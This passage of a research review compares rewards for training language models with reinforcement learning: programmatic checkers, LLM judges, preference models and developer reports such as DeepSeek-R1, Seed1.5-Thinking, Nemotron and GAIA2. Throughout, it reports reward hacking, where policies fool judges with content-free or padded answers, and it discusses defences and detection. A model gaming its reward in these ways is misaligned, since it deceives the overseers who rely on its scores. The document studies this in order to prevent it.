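The evidence for using a stronger judge is fairly good. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as gpt-oss-120b, though each setting was run only once. But size doesn't reliably predict how hard a judge is to fool. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of answers designed to fool it, while a mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%. In Lyu and colleagues' study, a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rejected nearly all kinds of content-free answer but accepted one kind on 84.7% of problems.

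A specialized judge can be safer if it gives a verdict without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, so a judge that skips this step is less open to manipulation. They trained a policy with xVerify, a judge of this kind, and xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Lyu and colleagues used a smaller version of xVerify and found no exploitation in any run. The agreement between the two teams is encouraging, but xVerify works by comparing an answer with a reference, so it can't judge tasks that have no reference answer, such as writing a story.

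Giving a judge reference answers isn't enough to prevent exploitation, since the judges exploited in all three mathematics experiments had them. Checking answers with a program first doesn't prevent it either if the judge can overrule the program. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the matching program correctly rejected the content-free answers, but the judge then accepted them.

Blocking known tricks one at a time also achieves little. When Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected the kind of content-free answer that had taken over an earlier run, another kind took over, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. For problems like theirs, a program could require a whole number as the final answer, which would block all such answers. But a program that can find the number can also compare it with the stored answer, so the judge is hardly needed.

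There is less evidence that an ensemble of judges prevents exploitation. The combinations in the previous section sometimes raised scores, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges made the same kinds of error in almost the same proportions, so a policy that learns to exploit one judge may well earn undeserved credit from others.

### Limiting how the policy changes

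Another approach keeps the judge and changes the training. Besides the KL penalty, Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularization, which steers the policy away from answers whose reward depends on tiny details. If meaningless formatting raises a wrong answer's score from 1 to 5, small changes in the policy's weights can change its reward sharply. The gradient measures how steeply the average reward $\bar R$ changes with the weights, and the method subtracts a penalty for steepness:

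$$\text{objective} = \bar R - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla \bar R \rVert^2$$

The setting γ controls the strength of the penalty. To estimate its effect, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again. In one experiment, this added about 0.09 seconds to an update, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training:

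| Method | 0.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty greatly improved the larger policy's accuracy but made little difference to the smaller one, whose results varied by several points between runs. It also lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points when the reward was already reliable. Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every column, and its gains were far larger with the judge than with the rule, so it probably reduced exploitation. Even so, both policies were much less accurate with the judge than with the rule under the same regularization, which supports using a program wherever one can do the checking.

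The theory behind gradient regularization assumes that similar answers have similar true quality. This can fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may favour a broad flaw. If a judge overrates every confident answer, for instance, small changes to the policy's weights won't alter the reward much, and the penalty won't discourage confidence. Many of the errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' study seem to be of this kind.

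### Checking a sample during training

None of these defences removes the need to check a sample of rewards independently. Huang and colleagues noticed the divergence by using GPT-4o to judge answers to 1,000 problems per checkpoint. For tasks with short answers, a program could make the same check more cheaply.

People can catch the crudest failures from a small sample. If 5% of a policy's answers have no content, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. Exploitation of partial credit on a medical rubric is harder to spot, because a reader has to compare each criterion with the answer and may need medical training. These experiments tracked exploitation mainly with programs and other language models, so they provide little evidence about how well routine human checks would work.

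Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They generate answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. Developers can use the measure to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which answers went wrong or to find faults in the rubric itself.

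### From small experiments to large training runs

The seeded experiments show what happens once a policy produces a rewarded flaw often enough, but not whether a large run would reach that point without seeding. Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy wrote a content-free answer about once in 9,000 attempts. At that rate, a run as long as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million answers, would produce nearly 600. In the seeded runs, a kind of answer had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold. But the 600 would include several kinds and be spread over thousands of training steps, and a judge would reject some of them. It is unknown whether rewards this scattered would be enough for any one kind to take hold.

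A more capable policy may also exploit different flaws. Lyu and colleagues could detect only the 14 kinds of answer they had listed, and Wang and colleagues knew which feature to count because they had planted it. A large model might write a persuasive argument for a wrong conclusion, which is much harder to recognize than an empty answer. But large developers can afford stronger judges than the 1.5B models that failed on GSM8K.

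The best evidence on policy size comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who repeated their medical experiment with 14B and 32B policies. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, incorrect credits started near 39% of new credits and rose by about 25 points, as they had with the 7B policy. Between 7B and 32B, larger policies were no better or worse at exploiting the same weak judge.

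## What developers report from their own training

Most of the experiments above used small models and changed one thing at a time. Companies that train large models publish technical reports describing the rewards they chose and sometimes their reasons. These reports rarely show whether another choice would have worked better, because few developers train a large model twice to compare rewards. Developers who sell or promote their models also have little incentive to describe failed attempts.

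The scores are also hard to interpret. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a study of an NVIDIA model, points out that most published recipes use a mixture of datasets, so their results don't show what any one dataset adds. In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, ByteDance warns that scores from two reinforcement learning runs can differ by up to 10 points. A gain of a few points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a particular reward helped.

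### Preferences before the checker

*Tulu 3* fits the rule of restricting reinforcement learning to tasks a program can check almost exactly. After supervised fine-tuning, the Allen Institute trained the model on preference pairs with DPO, then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only for mathematics and countable constraints.

*Tulu 3* used DPO partly because it needed less compute. The developers also tried PPO with a learned reward model on the same prompts, and its average score was only slightly lower. But PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. They hadn't tuned the reward model and thought more work might improve the result, so *Tulu 3* doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails on preferences.

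Another of its experiments supports the rule more directly. When the developers added a reward model's score to the checker's reward on school mathematics problems, results on GSM8K were worse than with the checker alone, and the average over all benchmarks was noisier. This is a good reason to leave out the reward model's score where a program can check the answer, but it doesn't help with tasks that have no checker.

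The final RLVR stage brought modest gains. The 8B model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval. Its average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The developers chose the final version partly by its results on MATH and IFEval, so those two gains probably overstate the improvement slightly. Some other runs reached 84.8% on IFEval but did worse on other benchmarks, which resembles the over-optimization of constraints in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment.

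### Preferences late in training

DeepSeek used programs to assign all the rewards for R1's reasoning tasks, which covered mathematics, code, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

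DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to determine. It also did relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering, even though tests can check it, because each evaluation took too long.

For general requests, DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400. The developers say they set this limit because more steps with a preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

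The table compares scores before and after each of R1's two reinforcement learning stages. The first stage focused on reasoning, and the second combined reasoning with general requests.

| Benchmark | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1534 → 1687 | 1746 → 2029 |
| IFEval (countable constraints) | 71.7 → 72.0 | 78.1 → 83.3 |
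| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

The first stage improved reasoning considerably but had little consistent effect on general requests. In the second stage, scores for general requests rose by 17 to 26 points. The preference rewards probably account for much of that rise, although these scores don't show how much of it came from the last 400 steps and how much from the 1,300 before them.

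The ArenaHard gain calls for some caution because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to judge the training pairs for its helpfulness reward model. The policy therefore trained on a standard close to the benchmark's.

DeepSeek's developers say that dependable rewards are hard to build for writing and that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks is an open problem. For tasks without a reliable reward, they had people help create examples for supervised fine-tuning and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

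### Checkers and preferences in the same run

ByteDance divided its training problems into "verifiable" and "non-verifiable" and trained on both together. For the verifiable problems, programs tested code and checked the answers to 22 kinds of puzzle, but an LLM judge compared the model's answer with a reference answer for about 100,000 problems in mathematics and science. So ByteDance's "verifiable" problems are those with a definite answer, whether or not a program checks it.

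The judge had to recognize equivalent answers, such as 2¹⁹ and 524,288. ByteDance's first judge was inconsistent on such cases, so the developers trained another that reasons before deciding. On 456 answers labelled by people, the reasoning judge was right 99.3% of the time and the first judge 82.7%. The developers had picked these answers from cases the first judge handled unreliably, so the gap would be much smaller on ordinary answers. During training, both judges were more than 98% accurate.

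ByteDance also says that reasoning makes the judge harder to exploit, but *Seed1.5-Thinking* gives no measurements of exploitation for either judge. Huang and colleagues suspected the opposite, that a misleading answer can steer a judge's written reasoning, and training runs give some support to their suspicion.

For creative writing, translation and role-play, ByteDance used a pairwise reward model and set the reward to the probability the model assigned to its verdict. The developers report that this made training on a mix of these tasks and program-checked tasks more stable. They suggest that a pairwise model produces fewer extreme scores than a conventional reward model, so its scores stay closer to those from the checkers and the two kinds of reward conflict less.

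This explanation is plausible. A probability lies between 0 and 1, like a pass-or-fail reward, while a Bradley–Terry score can be any number. If a good story scored 9 and a correct program scored 1, the story could dominate the update. GRPO would remove much of that difference by rescaling each group's rewards separately, but ByteDance describes a method with a value model, as in PPO. The developers don't give figures for the improvement in stability.

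They also removed writing prompts on which an earlier model's preference score had already risen a lot, because in their experiments, training too long on such prompts made the policy stop exploring different answers too early.

### A wider meaning of "verifiable"

By 2026, NVIDIA was using the term RLVR for training that included preference rewards. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 37 datasets in 21 environments. An environment combines tasks with a way to run and score the policy's attempts. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, the training produced about 1.2 million rollouts, less than a quarter as many as R1-Zero's training did.

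The environments covered mathematics, code, science, puzzles and the use of software tools, but also safety and chat. NVIDIA chose different rewards for different tasks:

- For software repairs, the policy worked on a copy of a real project and earned a reward only if its patch passed the tests. This training had its own stage because each attempt took so long.
- For complicated instructions, the reward came from a rubric written in advance.
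- A generative reward model, trained partly on human preferences, supplied rewards throughout the "verifiable" stage and again in a separate RLHF stage at the end.

NVIDIA used preference rewards from the start, while DeepSeek used them only in the last few hundred steps. The report doesn't compare the two schedules, so it doesn't show which is better. It may matter that NVIDIA's reward model followed written principles, which let the developers specify how the policy should behave on topics such as safety.

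This practice doesn't fit the decision table in NVIDIA's own guide. But the guide defines a verifier broadly enough to include reward models, LLM judges and human preference labels, and under that definition the rule excludes very little.

The report's list of reinforcement learning data doesn't include SQL, the rule's usual first example. NVIDIA taught SQL through supervised fine-tuning on 96,500 examples, which it filtered with syntax checkers and five LLM judges. Each example came with an invented database schema. If the schemas had no data, a checker couldn't have compared query results, which may be why NVIDIA didn't use RLVR.

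NVIDIA also found that training in a single environment caused severe losses on other benchmarks, while training in all the environments together gave stable gains. The report gives no figures for this comparison. If the finding holds for other models, developers of general assistants have a reason not to train on SQL or code alone, even with an excellent checker.

Training on a single dataset can still be useful. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* trained a later NVIDIA model on five datasets in separate runs, each changing only a small set of added weights. Training on single requests with complex constraints raised the score on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of longer conversations, by 8.3 points. Training on software tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. Rajan's audit found that SWE-bench Pro V2's tests accept some wrong patches, so part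 of the second gain may come from incorrect fixes.

NVIDIA's next reports continue the broad approach. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one RLVR stage for tasks ranging from mathematics and structured outputs to safety, chat and "general model usability", so readers can no longer tell from the label alone whether a program, a rubric or a preference model gave the reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers two models. The larger one was trained with both RLVR and RLHF, and then learned from several specialized models, including one for alignment. The smaller one had only supervised fine-tuning and RLVR.

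Other developers use NVIDIA's tools, so their choices aren't fully independent evidence. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model trained with NVIDIA's version of GRPO and checkers from its NeMo Gym library. A shared library makes certain checkers easy to adopt, whether or not they are the best for a task.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA report, compares RLVR with more supervised training. The developers started RLVR from a model that had gone through its supervised examples about three times. The comparison model had gone through them about five times, until it stopped improving. RLVR matched or beat the extra supervised training in every area they tested. This is evidence for adding a reinforcement learning stage, but it doesn't show whether programs give better rewards than judges or preference models.

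### Advice to customers

OpenAI's guidance was written for customers who train a model for one job, so it is stricter than NVIDIA's practice in some ways. OpenAI recommends reinforcement fine-tuning for three uses:

- turning instructions into working code, such as configuration files that must pass fixed tests
- extracting facts into a set format, such as assigning standard medical codes to a patient's record
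- applying complicated rules, as in tax analysis or content moderation.

The last of these often requires judgment, and OpenAI lets customers grade answers with either Python code or another OpenAI model. Its guidance recommends a model grader for rich, open-ended answers that code can't assess. It advises customers to test the grader on a range of answers first and to include examples of great, fair and poor answers in its prompt.

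OpenAI requires that experts agree on the right answer. If they often disagree, the customer should rewrite the prompt, add context or divide the task into clearer parts. A medical answer could meet this requirement if doctors agreed on what it must contain, even though only a judge could grade it.

OpenAI and NVIDIA give different advice on partial credit. OpenAI prefers a score that rises gradually as answers improve, while NVIDIA suggests starting with pass or fail and adding intermediate rewards only when they measure real progress. Neither company supports its advice with a comparison of the two approaches, and the SQL experiments above didn't show a reliable difference between them.

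According to a notice on the guidance page, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so they can't follow the guidance there. Existing users can create training jobs for some months more, and their trained models will remain available until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI doesn't give a reason in the notice, so the closure isn't evidence that the method failed.

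### A judge exploited during development

Developers seldom publish details of a reward that went wrong. Anthropic's study of reward hacking in coding is one exception, and *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is another. The team at Meta built a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps, in which a policy carries out tasks for a user. Their checker compares every action that changes something with the actions that a person listed as necessary.

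Some details must match exactly, such as which email the policy replies to. The team uses an LLM judge for what it calls a soft check of a message's wording, since many versions are acceptable. The combination of exact and soft checks matched human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, compared with 72% for an LLM judge alone. The published precision and recall imply that the judge alone accepted roughly a third of the failed attempts. Its J was therefore about 0.5, while the combination's was above 0.9.

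When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the checker as a reward, the policy learned to exploit the soft check by filling its answers with irrelevant material that led the judge to wrongly accept them. This happened on search tasks, where the policy looks something up and reports the answer. The final message is the only action to check in these tasks, so almost the whole reward depended on the judge. In tasks with several actions, the exact checks would still have caught many failures.

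The team added another soft check, which looks at the style of an answer and is the same for every task. In later experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. That is a better result than Lyu and colleagues got by blocking one kind of content-free answer. A general style check probably catches more exploits than a ban on one of them. But it relies on a language model's judgment, so a policy might still learn to exploit it in a longer run.
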